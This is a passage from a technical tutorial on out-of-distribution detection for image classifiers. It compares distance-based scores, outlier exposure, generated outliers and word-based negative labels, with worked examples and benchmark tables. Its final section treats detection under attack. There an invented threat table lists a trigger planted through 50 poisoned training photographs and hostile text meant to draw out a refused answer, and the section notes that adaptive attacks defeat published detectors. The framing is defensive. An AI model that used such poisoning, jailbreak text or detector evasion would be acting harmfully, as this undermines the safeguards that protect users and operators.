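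Along the directions in which the features vary independently, each squared distance is a plain sum:

squared distance = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_D²/λ_D

Here l_d is the deviation from the class mean along direction d, and λ_d is the variance of ID features in that direction.

Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0) and two independent features with variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. If the features follow a normal distribution, about 61% of ID points have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (2, 0), and only about 0.03% have a larger one than (0, 2). A threshold of 5.99 on the squared distance, which gives a 5% false alarm rate, flags (0, 2) but not (2, 0).

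Apart from a constant and a factor of two, the score is the negative log density of the features under a normal distribution fitted to the nearest class. The method is therefore a density model like those for raw inputs, but it models a few hundred or thousand features instead of pixels. Lee and colleagues justify the normal distribution by showing that if every class has normally distributed features with the same covariance matrix, Bayes' rule gives label probabilities of exactly the form that a softmax layer computes. A softmax layer does not imply normally distributed features, however, because many other feature distributions fit the same layer. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the features of a trained network for normality and rejected it for each class.

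Sharing one covariance matrix can also distort the distances. If the cats in the body-length example are spread evenly between 40 and 50 cm, the dogs between 70 and 100 cm, and the two are equally common, the shared standard deviation is about 6.5 cm, which is too large for cats and too small for dogs. The pony scores over 300, but an animal of 60 cm, longer than any cat and shorter than any dog, scores about 5.4, the same as an ordinary dog of 100 cm.

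### Features that hide the event

Most features of a large network may have nothing to do with the event. If the example had 100 more independent features, each with variance 1 and unaffected by the event, they would add 100 to the squared distance on average, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. An ID point would then score about 102 on average and an input at (0, 2) about 116, so the event would raise the score by only about one standard deviation. The threshold for 5% false alarms would rise to about 127, and the detector would flag only about 22% of inputs at (0, 2), all of which the two-feature detector flagged.

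Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. The OOD images were clearly further away along the 120 directions with the largest variance. Along the others they looked like ID images, but those directions contributed much of the total. The proposed repair, relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more normal distribution to all training features regardless of class, with mean μ₀ and covariance matrix Σ₀, and subtracts the distance to it:

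s(x) = min over c of [(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)] − (h − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (h − μ₀)

A feature that has the same distribution in every class contributes equally to both terms and cancels. Suppose cats, dogs and rabbits are equally common and have means of −6, 0 and 6 on the second feature but identical means on all others. The second feature then has an overall variance of 24.25. At (0, 2), the relative score is 16 − 4/24.25, or about 15.8, regardless of the values of the 100 uninformative features. Fewer than 5% of ID points score above 4. In the CIFAR experiment, where the features cancelled less completely, the AUROC rose from 75.0% to 81.1%.

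Ren and colleagues point out that the relative score is a likelihood ratio. Using it amounts to assuming that unknown events follow one broad normal distribution around all the known classes. That assumption suits a new animal that falls between cats and dogs, but not an event that shows up only in features the known classes share. If a smeared lens moves an image to (20, 0), the first feature adds 100 to the ordinary Mahalanobis score but nothing to the relative one. A designer who expects smeared lenses should therefore keep the ordinary score or run both.

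### Nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues avoid the normal distribution altogether by storing the features of every training example. The program divides each feature vector by its length, does the same for the new input, and sorts the training vectors by their distance from it. The score is the distance to the k-th nearest:

s(x) = ‖z − z₍k₎‖, where z = h/‖h‖

Suppose the stored vectors are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and a new input has the features (3, 4). Dividing these features by their length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), and the distances to the stored vectors are 0.89, 0.28 and 0.63. With k = 2, the score is the distance to the second-nearest vector, 0.63.

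The choice of k determines how many similar training examples an input needs to count as familiar. With k = 1, one fox photograph mislabeled "dog" is enough to make similar foxes look familiar. With k = 50, that mistake has little effect, but if the training set has only three hairless cats, the 50th-nearest example to a fourth will be a quite different animal, and the detector may raise a false alarm. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100.

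Dividing by the length also removes information. An input with the features (1.5, 2) gets the same score as the one with (3, 4), so this score cannot be used to detect an image that contains only weak traces of the learned patterns, although the energy score can. But dividing keeps differences in length that are unrelated to the event from affecting the score. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, attribute the inconsistent performance of the ordinary Mahalanobis score to such differences, and report that dividing by the length first improved it consistently across 44 networks.

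The 2022 experiments with CIFAR-10 show how much the best detector depends on the event. The last two columns of the table are for a network trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of images with the same label. All figures are FPR@95, so lower is better.

| OOD data | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis, contrastive | Nearest neighbours, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
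| House numbers (SVHN) | 9.2% | 28.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 67.7% | 18.5% | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 6.0% | 24.7% | 33.6% | 20.1% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% | 13.0% | 8.1% |
| Places (Places365) | 83.5% | 47.8% | 28.4% | 23.0% |
| Average | 37.9% | 29.2% | 16.5% | 11.1% |

On the ordinary network, the nearest-neighbour detector has the better average, but the Mahalanobis score misses far fewer house numbers and iSUN scenes. Switching to contrastive training helps both detectors more than changing the formula does, although it makes the Mahalanobis score perform much worse on iSUN. The contrastive network also trained for 500 passes through the data instead of 100, so the loss may not account for the whole improvement.

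### ViM

*ViM* (2022), short for virtual-logit matching, combines the features with the logits. It relies on the observation that the features of ID inputs mostly lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the full feature space. The method works as follows:

1. Shift the features by a fixed vector so that the last layer needs no constant terms to compute the logits.
2. Find the D directions in which the shifted training features are largest. These span the principal subspace.
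3. For a new input, compute the residual r, the part of its shifted feature vector that lies outside this subspace.
4. Multiply the length of the residual by a constant α to get a virtual logit z₀. The constant puts virtual logits on the same scale as the highest real logits of the training data.
5. Add the virtual logit to the real ones and apply softmax. The score is the probability of the extra class:

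s(x) = exp(z₀) / (exp(z₀) + Σ exp(z_k)), where z₀ = α‖r‖

The fox from the shelter example has the logits 2.5, 3.5 and 1. Its ViM score is 0.29 with a virtual logit of 3 and 0.89 with a virtual logit of 6. Its energy is −3.87 in both cases because energy uses only these three logits. ViM ranks inputs in the same order as the sum of α‖r‖ and the energy. Guglielmo and Masana (2026) write ViM as this sum with the opposite sign in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A designer can therefore think of ViM as an energy score with a penalty for patterns that ID inputs lack. A fox whose features are a new mixture of familiar patterns has almost no residual, so it gets almost no penalty.

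The number of directions, D, is set by convention. *In or Out?* (2023) follows the original recommendation of 1,000 for networks with at least 2,048 features, 512 for those with 768 to 2,047, and half the number of features for smaller networks.

The four detectors differ considerably in what they store. The last column is for 512 features, 10 classes and 50,000 training images, and leaves out the classifier.

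| Detector | What it stores | Needs class labels? | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | One mean per class and a shared covariance matrix | Yes | About 267,000 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus an overall mean and covariance matrix | Yes | About 530,000 |
| Nearest neighbours | The features of every training example | No | 25.6 million |
| ViM | A shift, a subspace and the constant α | No | About 132,000 |

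Nearest-neighbour search is still fast, since software for approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of stored vectors, according to Sun and colleagues.

### Which layer to read

All four detectors usually use features from the last layer before the logits, but the designer can also compute a distance at any earlier layer. Lee and colleagues found in 2018 that earlier layers often did better. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN as OOD data. At the usual threshold, the Mahalanobis score on the last features alone missed 45.5% of the SVHN images, while a weighted sum of the scores from all layers missed 8.6%. It also helped to change each input's pixels slightly before scoring, moving the input closer to its nearest class, because this tends to reduce the distance more for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. The two changes together reduced the miss rate to 3.6%.

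Using a weighted sum assumes that one set of weights suits every event. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) tested this on chest X-rays in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell two conditions apart, pasted artificial objects onto held-out images, and computed the Mahalanobis score after every operation in the network. Early layers detected grey squares best, and the last hidden layer did poorly on them. Larger squares were easier to detect. A white ring was easiest to detect at a different depth, and the best weights for one object worsened detection of the other.

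They then hand-labelled half of the frontal X-rays in CheXpert, a large public collection, to find real events. In one test, they trained the network on X-rays of patients without any support device and used images showing pacemakers as the OOD set. In the other, they trained it on X-rays of men and used images of women as the OOD set. The table gives the AUROC for a ResNet-18.

| Detector | Pacemakers | X-rays of women |
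|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Mahalanobis, sum over all layers | 64.5% | 64.3% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers except the last hidden one | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The best position was after the 51st operation for pacemakers and after the 44th for women. Anthony and Kamnitsas used OOD images to find these positions, so the last row is an upper limit on what a designer without such images could achieve. A designer who knows the event is pacemakers and can collect a few dozen X-rays of them could choose the position the same way, and should then test that choice on other X-rays.

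For a system that must find both events, Anthony and Kamnitsas divided the network into four parts, each with its own detector and threshold, and flagged an image if any of the four detectors did. The average of the detection rate and the acceptance rate over both tasks was 71.4%, against 68.1% for a single score with optimised weights. They tuned the thresholds on the same two events, so this result is also an upper limit. Each extra detector also adds false alarms. Four independent detectors, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would together flag 18.5% of ID images, so the designer has to set the thresholds jointly.

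A hospital cannot learn from these figures whether the artefact affects the diagnosis. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (Anthony et al., 2024) therefore constructs an approximation of each image without its artefact and compares the classifier's accuracy on both versions. This separates images that only look different from those in which the artefact causes an error.

### What the encoder has learned

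The training labels determine which differences the encoder is trained to represent. This explains why the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats. A shelter that expects foxes might therefore train its encoder to recognise breeds or species, even if staff only need the answers "cat", "dog" and "rabbit".

Augmentation, by contrast, can make a change harder to detect. Developers often train on altered copies of each image, such as brighter or shifted ones with the same label, so that the alteration stops affecting the answer. Li and colleagues argue that a network designed to give the same prediction under such changes is badly suited to signalling them. The same is probably true of features close to the output. An encoder trained with random brightness changes is therefore a poor choice for detecting glare, and the designer should look at earlier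 layers or leave that alteration out of training.

A general encoder pretrained on a large collection, whether or not it is later adapted to the task, provides features that training on the task's labels alone would not. Ren and colleagues compared the options in 2021. One test uses the bacterial DNA described earlier, and another uses requests to a virtual assistant, with requests outside its range of tasks treated as OOD. The figures are AUROC.

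| ID data and OOD data | Encoder | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, pretrained only | 67.2% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| Known and unknown bacteria | Trained from scratch | 53.1% | 69.0% |
| Known and unknown bacteria | BERT, pretrained only | 48.5% | 60.4% |
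| Known and unknown bacteria | BERT, fine-tuned | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| Assistant requests | BERT, pretrained only | 75.5% | 92.0% |
| Assistant requests | BERT, fine-tuned | 97.9% | 97.6% |

Subtracting the overall distance helps most with pretrained features, which contain much information that is irrelevant to the task. Fine-tuning on the ID labels appears to remove much of this irrelevant information, and the advantage then disappears on images and requests. The advantage remains on bacteria, but there the relative score only matches the highest softmax probability, with both reaching 72.0% after fine-tuning.

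A more accurate classifier is not necessarily a better encoder for detection. When Ren and colleagues trained a network from scratch on the DNA data, its test accuracy rose from 82.2% after 50,000 steps to 85.7% after 500,000. Over the same period, the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis score fell from 66.2% to 53.1%, while that of the relative score rose.

### How much information the features contain

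A poor result can mean that the features of ID and OOD inputs are the same, or that the detector weighs those features badly. Li and colleagues separated the two causes in 2025. They studied four networks trained on ImageNet (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers), with ImageNet-OOD, iNaturalist and textures as OOD data. For each pairing of network and OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features and tested it on held-out ones. Ordinary detectors don't have labelled OOD examples, so Li and colleagues treat this classifier's AUROC as the best that any feature-based detector could achieve, and the shortfall from 100% as irreducible. On the more difficult OOD datasets, even this classifier could not separate the two groups cleanly.

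"Irreducible" is slightly too strong. A linear classifier separates two groups only if they differ along some direction, so it would do no better than chance at detecting inputs that scatter twice as widely as ID inputs around the same mean. The Mahalanobis score would detect these easily. On the real features, however, the linear classifier was hard to beat. In a later test on ImageNet-OOD with twelve networks, it consistently beat the best of six common detectors.

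To measure how much irrelevant features hurt detection, Li and colleagues combined ID and OOD features, found the directions of greatest variance in the mixture, and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. The Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, this improvement accounted for nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the linear classifier. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, which identify irrelevant directions from ID data alone, improved results for the ResNets on ImageNet-OOD but made little difference for the transformers or made their results worse.

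The useful directions also differed from one event to another. On the smaller transformer, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but considerably worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist. Li and colleagues conclude that feature-based detectors face a basic obstacle whenever nobody has specified the OOD data beforehand. A designer who has specified the data, however, may gain more from a modest sample of the event than from a better distance formula.

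Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion by theory in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They assume a distribution of each feature for ID inputs and another for OOD inputs, then derive the transformation that best separates the two while discarding irrelevant information. The best transformation depends on the assumed OOD distribution. If that distribution has heavy tails, for example, the best transformation sets small feature values to zero. Some popular detectors are designed to do the same, without making the assumption explicit. The derivation treats the features as independent, which is a considerable simplification.

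Larger encoders reduce the problem slowly. The largest of the twelve networks, ViT-G/14, was trained with DINOv2 on internet-scale image data without labels. With ImageNet as ID data and ImageNet-OOD as OOD data, the linear classifier's AUROC on ViT-G/14 features was still more than 5 points short of perfect. The best ordinary detector scored well below the linear classifier, and choosing the relevant directions again closed much of that gap.

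### Rankings across networks and training methods

A detector's rank in a published comparison may not carry over to another network. Guglielmo and Masana tested ASH-S, a method that sets small features to zero and enlarges the rest before computing the energy. With ImageNet as ID data, its AUROC was 89.7% on a ResNet-50 but 26.9% on ConvNeXt-B, which is below chance. ASH-S calculates how much to enlarge the features on the assumption that none are negative. The ResNet's features meet this assumption, but ConvNeXt and many other modern networks also produce negative features.

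Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier studied such changes systematically, using several training methods and OOD datasets grouped into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's feature space. On convolutional networks, energy and maximum logit led on near OOD data, but their lead shrank as the distance grew, and scores that use class means, decision boundaries or nearest neighbours became more competitive. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores for mid and far data were mostly those that measure the part of a feature vector outside the main directions of the ID features, as ViM's residual does. Dividing feature vectors by their length improved the Mahalanobis score in 93% of comparisons on a convolutional network and 61% on the transformer, but the score was still rarely among the best on these small images. On ImageNet, this normalized version was the best detector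 more often than any other, in 34% of cases.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these differences to neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier to gather the features of each class tightly around their mean and to align the last layer's weights with those means. Scores based on class means do well when collapse is strong, and residual scores do well when it is weak, as in the transformers they tested. A designer can measure collapse on the training data alone. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested whether this measurement is enough to choose a detector by training a predictor on one convolutional network, VGG-13, and applying it to another, ResNet-18. For each trained network, the predictor shortlisted about eight of the 22 scores. The gap between the best shortlisted score and the best of all 22 was smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed choice, by 55% on near data,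 75% on mid data and 80% on far data.

Part of this gain comes from having eight candidates. According to the paper's figures, random shortlists of the same size would have closed about 30%, 61% and 44% of the gap. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones. The designer also still needs OOD examples to find the best score on a shortlist.

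## Training on examples or descriptions of the expected events

A designer who can collect or describe some of the expected events can use those examples or descriptions to build the detector. The examples, called auxiliary outliers, may be real or generated inputs, and some recent models can use a list of words instead. The main risk is that the detector learns to detect the examples and little else.

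### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the classifier's training loss. The classifier learns the labels of ID examples as usual, but it also learns to give all K labels the same probability when the input is an outlier:

loss = average over ID examples of [−ln p_y(x)] + λ × average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σ ln p_k(x)]

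Here p_y(x) is the probability of the correct label. The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and these values had a negligible effect on classification accuracy. After training, the detector computes the ordinary MSP score, so the designer's knowledge affects the score only through the network's parameters.

Suppose the shelter uses photographs of foxes as outliers. The fox with logits 2.5, 3.5 and 1 contributes 1.54 to the second average. The contribution is smallest, at ln 3 or 1.10, when the model gives each label a probability of one third. Training therefore pushes the fox's MSP score from 0.31 towards 0.67.

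The designer doesn't need examples of the exact events if the outliers are varied enough. In the 2018 experiments, the OOD test data came from different datasets than the outliers. A CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% when it was trained with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of small pictures from the web. A film-review classifier's average AUROC rose from 61.6% to 89.3% with Wikipedia sentences as outliers. The method also reduced the likelihood paradox. PixelCNN++, a density model trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 15.8% for detecting house numbers. This rose to 75.8% after two more passes of training with a loss that penalised outliers for having likelihoods too close to those of ID images.

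When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. They also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. The area under the precision-recall curve, a metric that takes account of how rare OOD inputs are, was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. The number of images mattered less, since 50,000 pictures from the web collection worked almost as well as a larger sample.

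### A class for "none of these"

A designer can also give the classifier an extra label, K + 1, and assign it to every outlier. The classifier trains with its usual loss, and the detector's score is the probability of the extra label. This method also requires examples of the events, but it gives the network a separate output for them.

Li and colleagues tested how far such a class generalises. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers in the extra class, and tested it on the other classes of CIFAR-100. The model identified bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as OOD, but could not reliably identify mice or hamsters, which look more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

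This is a severe test because it uses only two kinds of outlier, and the 2018 results suggest that a few dozen kinds would do better. Li and colleagues used BERT, a language model, to measure how similar the name of each test class was to the names of the training classes. The shelter could easily run the same check before training, by listing the animals it expects and looking for any whose names are closer to "dog" or "rabbit" than to anything in the extra class.

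### What outlier training estimates

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what these methods would compute with unlimited data and a perfect network. Let L(x) be the likelihood ratio between the training outliers and the ID data. The probability that x is ID is then

r(x) = 1 / (1 + λL(x))

In this formula λ is the assumed ratio of outliers to ID inputs, so a weight of 0.5 corresponds to a stream in which one input in three is an outlier. Let m(x) be the highest label probability, assuming that x is ID. With higher values meaning more likely OOD, the ideal scores are:

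- extra class, using its own probability: 1 − r(x)
- extra class, using the highest probability of a known label: 1 − r(x)m(x)
- outlier exposure with MSP: 1 − r(x)m(x) − (1 − r(x))/K

The first score rises with L(x), so it ranks inputs exactly as the best possible test does if the events follow the same distribution as the training outliers. The same is true of a version of the energy score trained to be low on ID inputs and high on outliers. The other two scores also depend on how uncertain the label is. The table gives all three scores for invented values of r and m, with three known labels.

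| Input | r | m | Extra class | Extra class, known labels | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary dog | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| A dog beside a cat | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| A fox, with foxes among the outliers | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

A designer who wants to find foxes but let pairs of known animals through should use the extra class's own probability, because outlier exposure gives the pair and the fox nearly the same score. Bitterwolf and colleagues give a more extreme case, a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the ideal classifier gives every country the same probability for a picture of that side. Outlier exposure with poker chips trains the classifier to give equal probabilities for chips too, so the score can no longer separate chips from coins,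 while an extra class separates them easily.

The choice of method matters less on standard benchmarks. One comparison used CIFAR-10 as ID data and OpenImages, a large collection of varied photographs, as training outliers. The average FPR@95 on other datasets was 18.8% for the extra class's own probability, 16.5% for the version based on known labels and 15.2% for outlier exposure, compared with 53.0% for an ordinary classifier.

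The theory also explains the trouble with hamsters. A hamster has practically zero probability under both the ID distribution and the outlier distribution, so the ratio is effectively zero divided by zero, and the training data do not determine the score. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend outliers that cover the whole input space. No collection covers the whole space of photographs, so the score for an uncovered event depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

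### Generated outliers

A designer without examples of the events can generate outliers from the ID data. Methods that do this assume that the unknown events lie just outside the known classes. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) generates outliers in feature space. It fits a normal distribution to the features of each class, much as the Mahalanobis detector does, and draws points from the low-density edge. It then trains the classifier to give these points a different energy from ID features.

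Other methods generate pictures. Dream-OOD trains an encoder to place each image near the text vector of its class name, draws vectors from the edge of a class, and passes them to Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text. Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that the encoder's vectors need not correspond to the generator's, so a vector at the edge of a class for one may be well inside it for the other. Their own method, NCIS, avoids this by working with the generator's vectors throughout:

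1. For each training image, start from the text vector of its class name and adjust it slightly, so that Stable Diffusion becomes more likely to produce that image.
2. Train an invertible network that rearranges the vectors of each class so that some coordinates are always close to zero.
3. Fit a normal distribution to each class in the new coordinates, and draw points that are improbable under it.
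4. Convert each point back into a text vector and have Stable Diffusion make "a high-quality image" of it.

One picture generated for the class "leopard" was of a leopard-print boot, and one for "hamster" was a hamster in green clay. The classifier then trains on its usual loss plus

average over outliers of ln(1 + e^(−s(x))) + average over ID images of ln(1 + e^(s(x)))

where a small network computes the score s(x) from the energy. This is the standard loss for telling two groups apart. Under Bitterwolf and colleagues' analysis, the ideal s(x) is therefore the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between generated and ID images, which means that the generator defines the unknown events.

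The table gives the FPR@95 that Doorenbos and colleagues report for classifiers of CIFAR-100. NPOS is another method that works in feature space.

| OOD data | MSP, no outliers | VOS | NPOS | Dream-OOD | NCIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 87.4% | 78.5% | 11.1% | 58.8% | 14.4% |
| Places (Places365) | 81.7% | 84.6% | 79.1% | 70.9% | 8.7% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 76.4% | 59.1% | 56.3% | 24.3% | 21.7% |
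| Scenes (iSUN) | 76.0% | 72.5% | 51.7% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Textures | 79.4% | 75.4% | 35.2% | 46.6% | 7.9% |
| Average | 80.2% | 74.0% | 46.7% | 40.3% | 10.8% |

Much of the improvement may come from how the program resizes the generated images rather than from what they show. Doorenbos and colleagues started from a version with Dream-OOD's vectors and changed one component at a time, using 6,400 outliers. The average FPR@95 fell from 48.8% to 12.8%, and 21 of those 36 percentage points came from changes to the resizing. Performance dropped sharply when the resizing in training did not match that of the test images. They conclude that OOD detectors rely more on low-level image statistics than on meaning. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that real outliers can cause the same problem. If a developer resizes them differently from the ID images, a network can separate the two groups perfectly in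 training without learning anything that helps with new data.

The advantage was also smaller on larger photographs. With 100 ImageNet classes as ID data, NCIS had an average FPR@95 of 33.9%, compared with 41.4% for a nearest-neighbour detector that uses no outliers. But on textures, NCIS missed 44.8% of the images, while the nearest-neighbour detector missed only 12.9%. Most of the test sets in both experiments show scenes or textures, so a shelter can infer little from them about detecting foxes. NCIS is also unsuited to fields such as medical imaging, because Stable Diffusion cannot generate realistic images in those fields.

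### Unwanted classes described in words

A vision-language model such as CLIP lets the designer describe the events without any pictures. The designer writes down the known labels and a list of unwanted ones, and the detector compares the image with both. If c(x, t) is the cosine similarity between image x and text t, and T is a temperature, then

s(x) = U / (U + V), where U = Σ exp(c(x, t)/T) over unwanted labels, and V is the same sum over known labels

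NegLabel, a method from 2024, uses a score of this form. Its unwanted labels together act like one extra class, and it needs no further training. Suppose a picture of a fox has similarities of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.19 to "cat", "dog" and "rabbit", and of 0.15 and 0.14 to the unwanted labels "lorry" and "printed page". With T = 0.01, the score is about 0.0002, so the detector accepts the picture as a dog. If the designer adds "fox" to the unwanted labels, with a similarity of 0.29, the score rises to 0.99.

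This score is also related to the likelihood ratio. CLIP learns by matching images to their captions, and if it did so perfectly, exp(c(x, t)/T) would be proportional to p(x | t)/p(x). The unknown p(x) cancels in U/V, which leaves a likelihood ratio between pictures typical of the unwanted labels and pictures typical of the known ones in CLIP's training data. The score doesn't use the shelter's own photographs, so a feature that its camera regularly produces could cause false alarms that a detector trained on those photographs would avoid.

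Which events the detector can find depends on how the designer chooses the words. NegLabel selects them automatically from a large lexical database, preferring words whose meaning is far from the known labels. This works better for printed pages and lorries than for foxes, because "fox" is close in meaning to "dog". The designer can also ask a language model for classes that someone could mistake for the known ones, which for the shelter might include "fox", "ferret" and "hare". Sensor faults are harder to detect with words, because a blurred dog still matches "dog" even if the designer adds "a blurred photograph". Attacked images are also difficult, because no words describe their altered pixels.

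### Benefit and specialisation

How much a detector gains from training on outliers depends on how well they cover the expected event. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with an extra class for outliers, which came from three different collections. The first column of results in the table gives the FPR@95 for MSP on a classifier trained without outliers, and the other columns give it for the probability of the extra class.

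| OOD data | No outliers | House numbers as outliers | OpenImages as outliers | 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 48.3% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| OpenImages | 66.4% | 64.4% | 0.1% | 25.2% |
| Portraits (CelebA) | 83.8% | 67.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.9% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 24.8% |
| Random pixels | 75.7% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The detector trained on house numbers detects every house number but no random pixels, and it is hardly better than MSP on OpenImages. The two varied collections nearly eliminate misses on portraits, which suggests that training on varied outliers can help a detector catch events nobody specified.

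CIFAR-100 is the exception, because the extra class trained on OpenImages made detection worse. A classifier with the same augmentation but no outliers missed fewer CIFAR-100 images (60.4%); the other classifiers used less augmentation. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the miss rate rose from 80.6% to 93.9%, almost as high as random flagging would produce. This is probably because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs resemble each other more than either resembles OpenImages, so the detector confuses them.

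80 Million Tiny Images did far better as a source of training outliers when the test was CIFAR-100, but both CIFAR datasets are subsets of that collection. The researchers removed the duplicates, but CIFAR-100 is still much closer to a sample of the training outliers than to an unseen event. The good CIFAR results from 2018 therefore depend partly on an unusually well-matched source of outliers, which its creators have since withdrawn because it contained offensive images.

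The benefit is large when the outliers cover the category. In another of Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments, the ID data were nine broad groups of animals from ImageNet, and the outliers were ImageNet's remaining classes. The extra class reduced misses on a separate collection of cars from 73.2% to 0.01%, on aircraft from 50.2% to 0.3%, and on flowers from 60.1% to 20.7%. The improvement was probably smaller for flowers because ImageNet has very few flower classes but many vehicle classes.

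Combining the extra output with the classifier's confidence limits the loss in performance when the training outliers are a poor match for the actual events. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network with one output to separate CIFAR-10 from house numbers and other outputs to classify the CIFAR-10 images. The first output alone had an AUROC of 48.6% on OpenImages, and multiplying its ID probability by the highest label probability raised this to 82.4%. That is about what an ordinary classifier achieves, so the combination adds nothing for events the outliers do not cover. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend this kind of score as the safest option when the events are unknown.

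Outlier exposure can also make the classifier less accurate on the known classes. In 2025, Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another with outlier exposure, using a weight of 0.5 and a varied set of outliers called TIN-597. Outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits. But accuracy fell on ordinary test images, and it fell by over 10% on covariate-shifted images of the known classes, which included corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and photographs from other collections. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to training the network to be uncertain about a wide range of inputs. A shelter that expects foxes but also wants correct labels for slightly blurred dogs might therefore lose more from outlier exposure than it gains.

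Outlier exposure does not reduce classification accuracy by the same amount in every set-up. With OpenImages as outliers, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an accuracy of 95.1% after outlier exposure and 95.2% without it, but only on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. A designer can avoid the risk of losing accuracy by training a separate network to tell ID inputs from outliers and leaving the classifier as it is. Detection is then somewhat worse, because the two tasks no longer share features. In the OpenImages experiments, the average FPR@95 was 23.5% for a separate network and 19.6% for a shared one.

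## Events produced by an attacker

An attacker can choose an input after the designer has chosen the detector's score, whereas a camera fault does not depend on the detector. Every score fails to flag some out-of-distribution inputs. The designer can hope that accidental events won't produce those inputs, but an attacker has a reason to look for them.

The miss rate on a fixed test set therefore puts no limit on the miss rate in use. Suppose each of 100 dog photographs has 20 altered versions that the shelter's classifier labels "rabbit", and the detector flags 19 of every 20. On a test set of all 2,000 altered photographs, the miss rate is 5%. An attacker who can find the remaining version of each photograph gets past the detector every time. If A(x) is the set of inputs that the attacker can make from x, the relevant quantity is

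worst-case miss rate = share of originals x for which some x′ in A(x) achieves the attacker's aim and has s(x′) ≤ τ

Any attack that an evaluator tries gives only a lower bound on this rate, because a better attack may exist.

### What a threat specification adds

The designer describes an accidental event as a distribution of inputs, but has to describe an attack by what the attacker wants and can do. The table gives an invented specification for each of the three categories in this section.

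| Part of the specification | Small changes to an image | Planted trigger | Hostile text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Any wrong label | The label "rabbit" whenever a sticker is visible | An answer to a request that the model should refuse |
| Permitted changes | Up to 8 brightness steps out of 255 in each pixel | 50 training photographs, and a sticker in later ones | Any text of up to 2,000 words |
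| Knowledge of the detector | The score but not the threshold | None | Complete |
| Number of tries | Ten a day | One | Unlimited |

The aim determines which attacks succeed, and the designer also has to decide whether the detector should flag failed ones.

An attacker who knows which detector an attack must avoid can design the attack around it. This is called an adaptive attack, and it can succeed where a standard attack fails. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used adaptive attacks to defeat many published detectors, and concluded that the properties believed to be intrinsic to attacked inputs are not in fact intrinsic to them.

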